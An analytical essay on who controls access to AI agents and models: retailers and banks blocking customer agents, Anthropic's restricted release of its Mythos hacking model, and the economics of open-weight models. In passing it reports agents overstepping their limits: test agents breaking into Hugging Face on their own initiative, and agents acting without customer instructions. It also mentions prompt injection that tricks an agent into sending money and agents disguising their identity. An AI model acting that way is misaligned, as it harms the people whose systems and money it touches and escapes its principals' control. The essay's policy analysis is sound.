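Companies can block agents more effectively when agents have to identify themselves. Identification is also useful for other reasons. For example, it helps a shop trace the fault when an agent places a mistaken order. But an agent that pretends to be Chrome may still get in, so requiring identification rewards dishonesty unless honest agents have some right of entry. A name in a user-agent string also proves little, because anyone can type "Muse" there. Meta says it is developing a protocol called Poppy to tell companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed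 AI Agents*.

### Amazon's block on Muse

Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse. Meta declined, and on the evening of 20 September 2026 Amazon began blocking the agent. Users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon based the notice on its contract with customers, which the Ninth Circuit had not disturbed, and did not mention hacking.

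According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Meta had never told it that Muse would use the store, that Muse didn't identify itself, and that it seemed to capture customers' passwords and collect data from their accounts. Meta had already said that Muse keeps passwords in secure storage and uses them without seeing them, that it asks users to confirm sensitive actions, and that a second agent, Sentinel, checks whatever Muse sends online. Muse can also pay with a single-use card number, according to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*. All of these assurances come from Meta, and Amazon can't easily check them.

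Amazon argues more broadly that a business may choose its partners. In a statement about Comet, it said that delivery apps respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison has some merit, because a shop has to deal with the returns and complaints when someone else's agent orders the wrong thing. But a delivery app sells the restaurant's food through its own service, whereas an agent may only press the buttons its user would have pressed.

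Amazon also has money at stake. It earns tens of billions of dollars from advertising, which works only if people look at it (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Agents also bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon was trying to protect its own AI tools from competition (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026). Those tools include Alexa for Shopping, which Amazon put in its main search bar in May 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push*, 2026), and Buy for Me, an agent that buys from other brands' websites.

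Amazon says that Buy for Me identifies itself and that brands can opt out, so it offers others the choice it demands for itself. But the choice is worth more to Amazon. A small brand that turns away Amazon's agent gives up sales it may badly need. A shopping agent that can't use Amazon is much less useful to its owner, who may go back to shopping by hand or try Alexa.

### Why the banks refused

In October 2026 several large American banks set limits on outside agents.

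| Bank | Its rule for outside agents | What customers may still do |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No logging in with a customer's password | Share balances and other data through approved services |
| Citigroup | No logging in and no transactions | Share limited data through approved services |
| Bank of America | Restricted access while it works out who is liable for payments | Share balances through approved services |
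| Charles Schwab | No unauthorised agents | Share data; it is also building connections for agents that can't move money |
| Wells Fargo | Agents allowed, at the customer's own risk | Use an agent, though the bank may end its access at any time |

The security case for blocking agents is stronger at banks than at Amazon. An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks exactly like the customer, according to National Law Review. It can do everything the customer can, and the bank has no separate record of what it did. A criminal could build a fake agent to collect passwords, or hide instructions in a web page that trick a real agent into sending money. Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts* reports that Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, spoke of "rogue agents" that might number in the thousands. It also mentions agents' part in the July breach of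 the AI company Hugging Face.

The damage so far appears small. Some agents reportedly tried to do things that customers hadn't asked for, but Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed report of a customer losing money. Morgan Stanley blocked outside agents even though it said it had seen no rogue ones. Schwab was blocking "tens and twenties" of attempts by major agents a week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. A bank can't sensibly wait for large thefts before acting, but these figures don't show how risky a well-made agent is.

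The banks' commercial reason for restricting agents is that agents might move customers' money to accounts that pay more interest. The average American checking account pays 0.1% a year, so a household that moves $5,000 to an account paying 3.3% gains $160 a year. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and that paying 3% on them would cost $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined earnings. The cost would be lower if many customers left their money where it was, and banks would probably pass some of the cost on to borrowers.

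Both motives lead to the same policy, so we can't tell from the blocks alone which matters more. The commercial explanation doesn't easily account for Wells Fargo, which is one of the three banks with the most to lose from moving deposits but still let agents in. It made customers responsible for everything their agents do, which suggests that banks care a lot about who pays for mistakes. It may also expect few customers to accept these terms.

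Most of these banks still let approved services read a customer's balance. An agent with read-only access can tell its owner that $5,000 is earning almost nothing, but the owner must still log in and move the money, which people tend to put off.

Meanwhile, the banks are building agents and similar tools of their own. JPMorgan is developing one called Smart Cash to move idle money, and Schwab has launched an assistant called Charley, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*. These tools may well be safer than an outside agent that has the customer's password, but they are also less likely to recommend a rival bank.

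### Refusals that nobody decided on

It can be hard to tell whether a company is refusing agents or just hasn't arranged to work with them. National Law Review lists Delta Air Lines among the companies that have shut agents out. But according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, Delta said only that it has no integration that lets outside agents book flights on its website, and did not confirm that it deliberately blocks any of them. In either case, travellers may be unable to book through an agent.

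Sites also block some agents by accident. Walmart is one of Muse's retail partners, but its tests for telling people from software have stopped Muse partway through a purchase. The property site Zillow admits that its defences sometimes block agents it allows. If people can't tell a blocked agent from a poor one, they may abandon good agents, and a platform's own agent will look more reliable than its rivals.

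Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, now blocks agents from some pages by default. For websites that have joined its service since 15 September 2026, the default settings admit search engines but block agents and training-data crawlers on pages that carry advertisements. Owners can change these settings, but many people never change a default, so Cloudflare's choice may keep agents out of websites whose owners have no opinion about them. The focus on pages with advertisements suggests the same commercial worry as Amazon's, though a small news site that depends on advertising has far less other income than Amazon does.

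### Platform agents and user-controlled agents

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that it matters who controls the agents through which people use the internet. A platform agent is controlled by the company whose service it runs on or steers users towards. If such agents become the normal way to shop, search and communicate, Kapoor and colleagues expect that surveillance will increase, platforms will become harder to leave, and companies that already dominate will grow stronger. They prefer user-controlled agents, which they call "agent advocates". To make these possible, they call for public access to computing power and to capable models that the platforms don't own, common standards for connecting agents safely, and rules that stop platforms from excluding competitors.

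In the National Bureau of Economic Research paper *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) instead distinguish between agents that work within one platform and agents that work across many. Suppose a kettle costs $40 on Amazon and $34 elsewhere. An agent confined to Amazon can find the best offer there, but it can't save its user the $6. An agent that works across platforms also lets a user change shops without teaching a new agent their tastes.

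The two distinctions are easy to confuse, and they come apart in practice.

| Agent | Where it can act | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa for Shopping | Amazon's store | Amazon |
| Buy for Me | Other brands' websites, from inside Amazon's app | Amazon |
| Muse | Any site that admits it | Meta |
| A downloaded model on the user's own computer | Any site that admits it | The user |

Muse works across platforms, but Meta, which also sells advertising, controls it. If Amazon had to admit Muse, shoppers would gain a choice, but Meta might gain Amazon's current position between shops and their customers. The dispute is largely between two platforms, and a victory for Meta wouldn't give users control.

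A smaller company's agent isn't necessarily loyal to its user either. On 27 November 2026, two Californians brought a proposed class action against Perplexity. They allege that Comet kept sending Perplexity the full address of every page they visited after they had switched off access to their browsing history, according to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*. The court hasn't ruled. Perplexity defended users' right to choose an agent in its dispute with Amazon, but if the allegation is true, it ignored the choices users made in its own settings.

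A model that runs on the user's own computer comes closest to what Kapoor and colleagues want. It also fits the Ninth Circuit's reasoning best, because no outside company directs it. But that also means no company takes responsibility for what it does. Meta can negotiate with Walmart, and it covers some losses on purchases made through Muse, up to $1,000 a claim. A tenant who downloads a free model can do neither, so a bank that wants someone to answer for mistakes has the least reason to admit that tenant's agent.

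### Whether a right to connect would be safe

Von Thun of the Open Markets Institute worries that users can't easily leave an agent that knows them well, and can't tell whose interests it serves. Interoperability rules, which require companies to let other companies' products connect to theirs on common terms, would address the first worry. They could cover both an agent's access to a website and a user's right to take their stored preferences to a new agent.

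Such a connection can be much safer than sharing a password. A bank could give an agent a digital key that lets it read the balance and pay up to $200 a day, only to people or companies the customer has paid before. If a criminal tricked the agent, the money could go only to one of these, such as the landlord or the electricity company. The bank would also know which agent had acted and could cancel its key without changing the customer's password. Similarly, the online shopping company Shopify has tools that let agents fill in checkout details and submit an order once the buyer has confirmed it, but buyers must complete any identity check themselves.

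Even with a common technical standard, however, each company can still limit what an agent may do. Schwab is building its connections on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI systems to outside tools, but will forbid transfers even though the protocol would permit them. So a law that required open connections but let each bank choose the permissions could leave customers with the same options they have now.

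Letting agents move money only between accounts in the same customer's name would be one way to separate concerns about theft from concerns about competition. A thief would gain little from most such transfers, while the customer could still collect the $160. Criminals sometimes open accounts in other people's names, so the rule could require the receiving bank to confirm the customer's identity, and the customer could approve each transfer in the sending bank's own app. Bank of America already says that a human should approve money leaving an account. If a bank still refused transfers with these checks in place, fear of theft would be a less convincing explanation.

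### Who should pay when an agent makes a mistake

A duty of loyalty would address von Thun's other worry. The company behind an agent would have to put its user's interests before its own, much as a trustee must, so it couldn't choose a more expensive kettle in return for payment from the seller. The duty might also forbid the company from collecting browsing data that the user had refused to share.

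But a loyal agent can still be fooled, and it can be a nuisance to others. A user who wants a kettle from Amazon might be glad for the agent to pose as Chrome, so the duty of loyalty would have to stop short of deceiving third parties. The duty also wouldn't give an agent access to a site that blocks it.

Loyalty does not settle who pays for an agent's honest mistakes. Chase's new terms, which take effect on 1 January 2027, treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own, and Wells Fargo's are similar. Suppose, for illustration, that the household with $5,000 has a 1% chance each year of its agent losing all the money to fraud, which makes the average loss $50 a year. Suppose also that the bank must pay the higher rate to replace the deposit, so that it loses the $160 the household gains.

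| Who bears the fraud loss | Household | Bank | Agent's company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | +$110 | −$160 | $0 |
| Bank | +$160 | −$210 | $0 |
| Agent's company | +$160 | −$160 | −$50 |

The household gains on average in every row, though one that needs the $5,000 for rent might be wise to refuse the risk in the top row. Another advantage of making the agent's company pay is that the company can do the most to prevent the mistake. It could recover the $50 through a higher subscription price, and the household would still be $110 better off.

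The bank loses in every row. Settling liability would remove one of its reasons to refuse agents but would not change the $160, so clear rules about fraud would probably not be enough for banks to open their accounts to agents voluntarily.

### What data-access law covers

In October 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule, under Section 1033 of a federal finance law, that required banks to provide account data free of charge to customers and to third parties those customers had authorised. Bank trade groups sued the same day. A federal court in Kentucky stopped the bureau from enforcing the rule, and the first deadline, 1 April 2026, passed without effect. In August 2026 the bureau sent a revised proposal to the White House for review. According to National Law Review, it is still undecided whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's authorised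 representative.

A fee of a few dollars a month would use up much of a small saver's gain from a better interest rate, while a large company like Meta could pay it for its users. A narrow definition of a representative could exclude agents. Even the original rule was about sharing data, so it would have preserved the banks' current policy of letting an agent look at an account but not act on it.

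European Union law goes further. The second Payment Services Directive requires banks to let licensed firms start payments from a customer's account if the customer agrees. If a payment is unauthorised, the bank normally refunds the customer first, so the customer doesn't have to work out whose software failed. The bank can then recover the money from the firm if the firm was at fault.

The directive shows that a legal right to act through somebody else's software can coexist with protection against fraud. But it was written for payment companies, and an agent that can also shop, negotiate and read email can go wrong in many more ways. A licence also costs money and requires a firm to meet security standards. Meta and OpenAI could manage both, but a tenants' association that had built an agent for its members probably could not, and would have to rely on a company that already had a licence.

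## Limiting who may use models that can break into computers

While Amazon and the banks decide where other people's agents may go, AI developers can refuse people access to a model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into computers that the company would not put it on general sale. Anthropic first gave about 50 organisations access so they could repair their software before criminals had anything similar. The decision may have protected millions of people who knew nothing about it, but it also let a private company choose whose software to protect first.

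### What the model could do

All large programs contain mistakes, and some let an outsider crash a machine, steal data or take control. Finding these flaws used to take rare skill, so many went unnoticed for years. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and nearly always without human help. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, would have let an attacker crash any machine running it. Others in Linux would have let an ordinary user take over the whole machine.

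Anthropic chose these examples, but outside organizations also got strong results with the model. A May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multi-stage attacks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

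The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. But turning a flaw into a working attack takes a different skill from finding it. Anthropic agrees that models on general sale already find many flaws, but says Mythos Preview is better at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting them. If so, the restriction held attackers back more than it did defenders, who mostly need to find and fix flaws.

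### Who got access, and how that changed

Anthropic named 11 launch partners, all based in the United States, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and JPMorgan Chase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Open-source software has code that anyone can read, and volunteers often maintain it.

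In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. The main criterion was how much harm a successful attack on an organisation's code could do, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

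A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public. This model was of the same class and had safeguards that block risky requests. Anthropic offered Glasswing members Mythos 5, an upgraded model without those safeguards. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both new models to all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it saw no other way to comply at once. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government appeared to be worried about a way round Fable's safeguards. It said this method had turned up only minor, already known flaws in the demonstration it reviewed.

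About 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access to Mythos 5 first, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The US government lifted its controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. For almost three weeks, defenders' access to the newest models depended on the US government as well as on Anthropic, and defenders outside the United States waited longest.

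Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply to one of three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

| Tier | Work it permits | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Attacking systems with the owner's permission, to test them | Organisations, for up to 75 people | Two weeks, though reviews are running late |
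| Specialized | The same for power grids, interbank transfers and similar systems | Organisations, for up to 25 people | None, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Access is now much broader than it was in April. A volunteer who maintains a small program can apply with a paid subscription and a passport. The price has also fallen by about two-thirds, from $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview to $40 for Mythos 5.2, the version that Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes.

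But the higher tiers favour established firms. A small testing company without recognised credentials must have been in business for at least a year and employ two certified testers. Security firms also need separate approval for each service they offer clients, and Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let customers prompt the model directly. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

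### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI presented its programme as more open. In April 2026 it was expanding access to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, while Anthropic was admitting about 40 organisations beyond its launch partners. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says no one should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and proposes objective checks, such as proof of identity. But OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, its most permissive model at the time, only to vetted security firms, organisations and researchers.

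By August the programme, now named Daybreak, had two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI measured how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as building a working attack from several flaws, and published the results in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, for ordinary customers | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
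| GPT-5.6-Cyber, through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

For this kind of work, passing the checks for Blue, the lower tier, gained a defender half a percentage point. The comparison is a little unfair because the test didn't measure finding flaws, analysing malicious software or checking patches, which are the tasks OpenAI designed Blue for. But some researchers complained that Blue's limits left them worse off than attackers who use downloadable models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

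In November OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, first to a limited number of Red customers. Both companies now admit many people to a tier for defensive work and few to a tier that permits attacks.

### What AI has already added to attacks

The case for restriction depends on whether AI lets one person or a small group do much more harm. In an August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described one criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic wrote that this would once have taken a team.

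In November 2025, Anthropic reported a spying campaign against about 30 organisations by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. Claude, Anthropic's model, did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for only a few decisions in each operation. If human labour were the only limit, automating 80% of the work would let the same staff run five times as many operations, and automating 90% would let them run ten times as many. The real gain was probably smaller, because only a few of the break-ins succeeded and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. A state-sponsored group has resources that an amateur lacks, so the campaign is better evidence that AI saves skilled attackers labour than that it replaces their skill.

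Both reports predate Mythos Preview. They cover only misuse that Anthropic caught on its own service, so they can't show how common such attacks are. Recorded Future (2026), a security company that tracks attacks more widely, found that most of the AI-enabled activity it observed in the first half of 2026 added to attackers' existing methods and did not run by itself.

Attackers are getting faster, though. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) describes one who took nine hours from the announcement of a critical flaw to build a working attack and aim it at government customers of the security firm Dream. The median company took 43 days to repair critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 the year before. This compares one very fast attacker with a typical defender, but such an attacker needs to find only one organization that hasn't yet repaired the flaw.

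Agents sometimes act without their principal's direction. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face on their own initiative, and OpenAI took days to find out, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the best-known argument for central control of dangerous technology. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been one if anyone could have built them at home from ordinary materials.

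1. If invention continues, some technology will eventually make mass destruction cheap and easy.
2. People's motives vary so much that, among the many who could then cause it, a few will want to.
3. Police can't reliably stop individuals before they act, and no world authority can make every country try.
4. So devastation is very likely unless prevention becomes far stronger than it is now.

Suppose *n* people can carry out an attack, and each has a probability *p* of attempting one in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one attempt that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million, that chance is about 1% with 10,000 capable people and above 99.99% with 10 million. With 10 million, there would be ten attempts in an average year, and police would have to stop 99.9% of them to bring the chance of a successful attack down to about 1%.

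Prevention that good would seem to require watching nearly everyone. Bostrom describes an extreme version in which each person wears a device that records them continuously and officers step in at signs of danger. He doesn't recommend building it now, and warns that a despotic government could use it to crush opposition.

Hacking fits the argument only loosely. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of half the world's output for more than a decade. Anthropic's figure of 100 million people is about 1.2% of humanity, and it counts people an attack would affect, most of whom would survive. Victims can often restore their systems, and attackers can't use a flaw once it has been repaired.

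Still, restricted release applies the same reasoning on a small scale, keeping *n* low by limiting who has the means. Anthropic checks users' identities, normally stores what they do with Mythos for 30 days to check for misuse, and can cut off their access. These controls apply only to people who use its service, so they are much milder than Bostrom's device, but they are useless against anyone who can get a similar model elsewhere.

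### Buterin's defensive technology

In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes instead that societies choose to speed up technologies that make defending easier than attacking, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and software that is very hard to break into. Buterin gives the example of Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and helped its people govern themselves locally. Where defence is easy, people have less need of a central authority to protect them, and one strong enough to stop every attacker could itself become the danger.

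Software suits this proposal well because someone has to write a repair only once, and copying it to a billion machines costs almost nothing. But a model that finds flaws for software owners to fix will also find them for a thief, so favouring defence requires a gatekeeper to decide who gets the model first. Buterin made a similar concession for more extreme dangers in a follow-up essay in 2025, where he suggested building the ability to cut the world's AI computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency.

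Project Glasswing combines the two approaches by using central control to give defenders a lead. Buterin also wants defensive tools to be democratic and decentralised, which Glasswing is not, because one company chooses the partners.

### Whether defenders used the time

In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Measured from April, that gives defenders a lead of about 8 to 14 months, and even 8 months is more than five times the 43 days the median company takes to repair a critical flaw. The lead would end sooner if a comparable downloadable model appeared, because users can remove such a model's safeguards, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out.

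Companies that repaired their own software made good progress in that time. After a month, Anthropic's partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and several said they were finding them more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and judged that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

Volunteer maintainers fared worse. Anthropic says over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched when it announced the project. By 22 May it had disclosed 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 repairs, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). People must confirm each flaw, report it, write a repair and test it. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

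After about five months, most of the findings were still not listed as fixed. Anthropic counted 26,153 findings, but its public ledger listed only 202 as fixed, or 0.8%, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Anthropic's dashboard gave 421, or 1.6%, and Garrity could not reconcile the two numbers. These percentages somewhat exaggerate the failure, since most findings await human review and many will prove minor or mistaken. Of the flaws that both Claude and a program's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about which flaws attackers are using and so has a stake in how people judge a rival source.

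Figures in Anthropic's update suggest that labour is scarcer than access to the best model. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code, at least five times as many as the open-source projects had repaired after five months of reports from Mythos Preview. The companies had paid staff who knew the code. Anthropic's $4 million in donations would pay 20 engineers $200,000 each for a year, which is very little help for more than 1,000 projects.

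Delay does some harm if known flaws accumulate faster than they are repaired. Michael Duffy, then the US government's acting chief information security officer, said the backlog of unrepaired flaws was larger than ever, according to E&E News' *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws*. Anyone who stole Anthropic's list of flaws could use it to break into software around the world.

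Repairing only some of a program's flaws helps more if attackers would find the same ones. Suppose a program has 50 serious flaws and its owner repairs 45. If attackers have an even chance of finding each of the other five, they will find at least one about 97% of the time, and the owner is hardly safer than before. But if the attackers' model tends to find the same 45, they may find nothing that still works. Garrity noticed that 18 of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger had patches before Anthropic reported them, which shows that separate searches sometimes overlap. When they do, attackers are more likely to find the flaws the owner found, so repairing those flaws is more valuable and leaving them unrepaired is more dangerous.

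### Who gets protected first

Choosing partners by the number of people at risk is defensible, because a repair to Firefox protects everyone who installs the update, including people Anthropic would never have admitted. Giving every applicant an equal share of access would have protected fewer people and made it more likely that dishonest applicants would get in.

However, the criterion misses software that matters to small groups. A tenants' association, for example, may have a website built with WordPress and a few free add-ons. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that systems for managing websites accounted for a third of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck newly recorded as exploited in the first half of 2026, many of them in WordPress add-ons. The developer of a single add-on would rarely meet the threshold of 100 million people. Such developers have been able to apply for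 Defense access since October, six months after Apple and Microsoft got the model.

Early access also gives some businesses an advantage over their rivals. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both launch partners, sell security to other companies, and competitors without Mythos Preview had to do the same work with weaker models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Anthropic earns money from the customers it admits, so it has a reason to favour large ones. However, there is no evidence that it rejected anyone for being too small to pay. A more extreme worry is that exclusive access to such a model could help a few people seize control of a state.

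A public body could choose the partners instead, and would answer to voters. But the order of 12 June shows that a government can handle access worse than a company. The government gave Anthropic no written details of its concern and treated foreign defenders as a risk because of their nationality. The order also led to the loss of a consumer model that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic argues that government should be able to block unsafe models through a process with clear rules set in law. The same standard would be reasonable for Anthropic's own decisions, with published criteria and an appeal to somebody outside the company. Anthropic now publishes criteria and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but it decides those reapplications itself.

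### What would show that the delay helped

A low number of attacks could mean that fears about AI-discovered flaws were overblown, that restricting access to the models worked, or that attackers hadn't caught up yet. Garrity draws the first conclusion from figures for the first half of 2026. Newly published flaws rose by 45% on the previous six months, while flaws that attackers were known to be using rose by only 10%. By July, attackers had used just one of the 126 flaws that Anthropic had found and that had entered the public register. But the median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of its use fell from 120 days to 80.

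A better test would start when attackers can obtain a model about as good as Mythos Preview. Testers would run that model on the partners' software as it stood in April 2026, and again on the versions that most people have installed by then. They would repeat this with similar software whose makers had no early access, because those makers will have repaired some flaws anyway. Suppose the model finds 100 serious flaws in the partners' old versions and 20 in the new ones, while the count for the other software falls from 100 to 70. The partners would have removed 80 flaws and the other makers 30, so early access would account for about 50 of the partners' repairs.

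The result could still be misleading, because Anthropic chose partners with unusually important software and often large security teams, which might have repaired more flaws without help. Comparing the organisations admitted in April with those admitted in June would reduce this problem, but the second group waited only eight weeks. The fairest comparison would be between organisations that narrowly met Anthropic's threshold and those that narrowly missed it.

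Evidence against the delay would be easier to recognise. If criminals caused serious damage through a flaw that Anthropic had known about for months and not yet reported, the restriction would have left the victim unaware of the flaw and failed to stop the attacker. Checking for this requires knowing when Anthropic found each flaw, reported it and learned that it had been repaired. Anthropic publishes a ledger but had updated it only twice by the time of Garrity's second count. It has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing, and such a body could keep those records and do the check itself.

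## Downloadable models and the supply of chips

Anthropic could choose who used Mythos Preview because people could reach the model only through services it controlled. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its developer's permission. (The "weights" are the numbers a model learns in training, so a copy of them is a copy of the model.) But running a capable model takes expensive, specialised chips, which few companies own in large numbers. People who use open-weight models may therefore still depend on the companies that own these chips.

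### What a downloader gains and still lacks

Suppose a tenants' federation downloads a model to help its members deal with landlords. The developer can't cut the federation off or replace the model with one that behaves differently. The federation can retrain it on local housing law and keep members' letters on machines it trusts. Large companies value the same freedom. Airbnb told congressional investigators that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight models "full flexibility", according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026).

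Licences can partly restrict this freedom. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, according to a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026). A developer can sue a company that ignores the licence, but it can't switch off the company's copy of the model.

The federation still needs chips to run the model and engineers to maintain it. A hosted model would spare it that expense but leave the provider in control of updates and access. Sharp and colleagues conclude that neither arrangement is inherently fairer.

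The federation can't count on getting the next version either. The developer may stop releasing weights, or its government may forbid their release. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Without new versions, the federation's copy stays as good as it was on the day of the download, while the landlord's agent improves.

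### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap by how many months pass before an open model matches the best closed one. In September 2026, Mozilla estimated three to six months (Tom's Hardware, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average (ChinaTalk, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*).

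Epoch counts from a model's public release, which makes the followers look closer than they are, because American companies often use their best models internally for months first. ChinaTalk's writer adds two months to account for this. In November 2026, Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored 186.3 on its capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. That 6.9-point lead was larger than the 4.8-point gain from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2.

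The public gap may be widening too. Fable 5.2 scores 65 on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months.

But in hacking, the lag was only about five months. The House committees report that by September, a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Anyone with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing could remove its safeguards.

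As with cheap models, a lag of some months matters little for looking up a tenant's rights but matters more when negotiating against a newer model.

### What one agent costs, and a thousand

Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when customers use them over the internet. The House investigators did not calculate what it costs a company to run an open-weight model on its own machines, but a rough estimate is possible.

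GLM-5.4, a recent Zhipu model, builds on one with 750 billion parameters, or weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, these take up 375 gigabytes, more than ten times the memory of a good laptop. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 gigabytes, enough to hold them. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the server costs $17,520 a month. If the server can generate 5 billion tokens in that time and each agent generates 10 million, it could support 500 agents.

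| Way of running the agents | One agent, per month | A thousand agents, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, at $40 per million tokens | $400 | $400,000 |
| A hosted open-weight model at a thirtieth of that price | $13 | $13,300 |
| The same open-weight model on rented servers | $17,520 | $35,040 |

These figures leave out the text that agents read, which can cost more than the text they write, and the wages of the people who maintain the servers. The thirtieth is also the most favourable case. Still, the pattern would hold even if the assumptions changed a lot. A person who wants one capable agent would waste money by renting a whole server, and will instead buy from a company that shares each server among many customers.

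Open weights give most people only indirect independence. They still run the model on someone else's chips, but several companies can host the same model, so a customer who dislikes one host can switch to another and keep the same agent. Users of Fable 5.2 can do this only if Anthropic agrees. If the federation ran a thousand agents, it could afford to run its own servers and would not depend on a hosting company.

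### Who has the computing power

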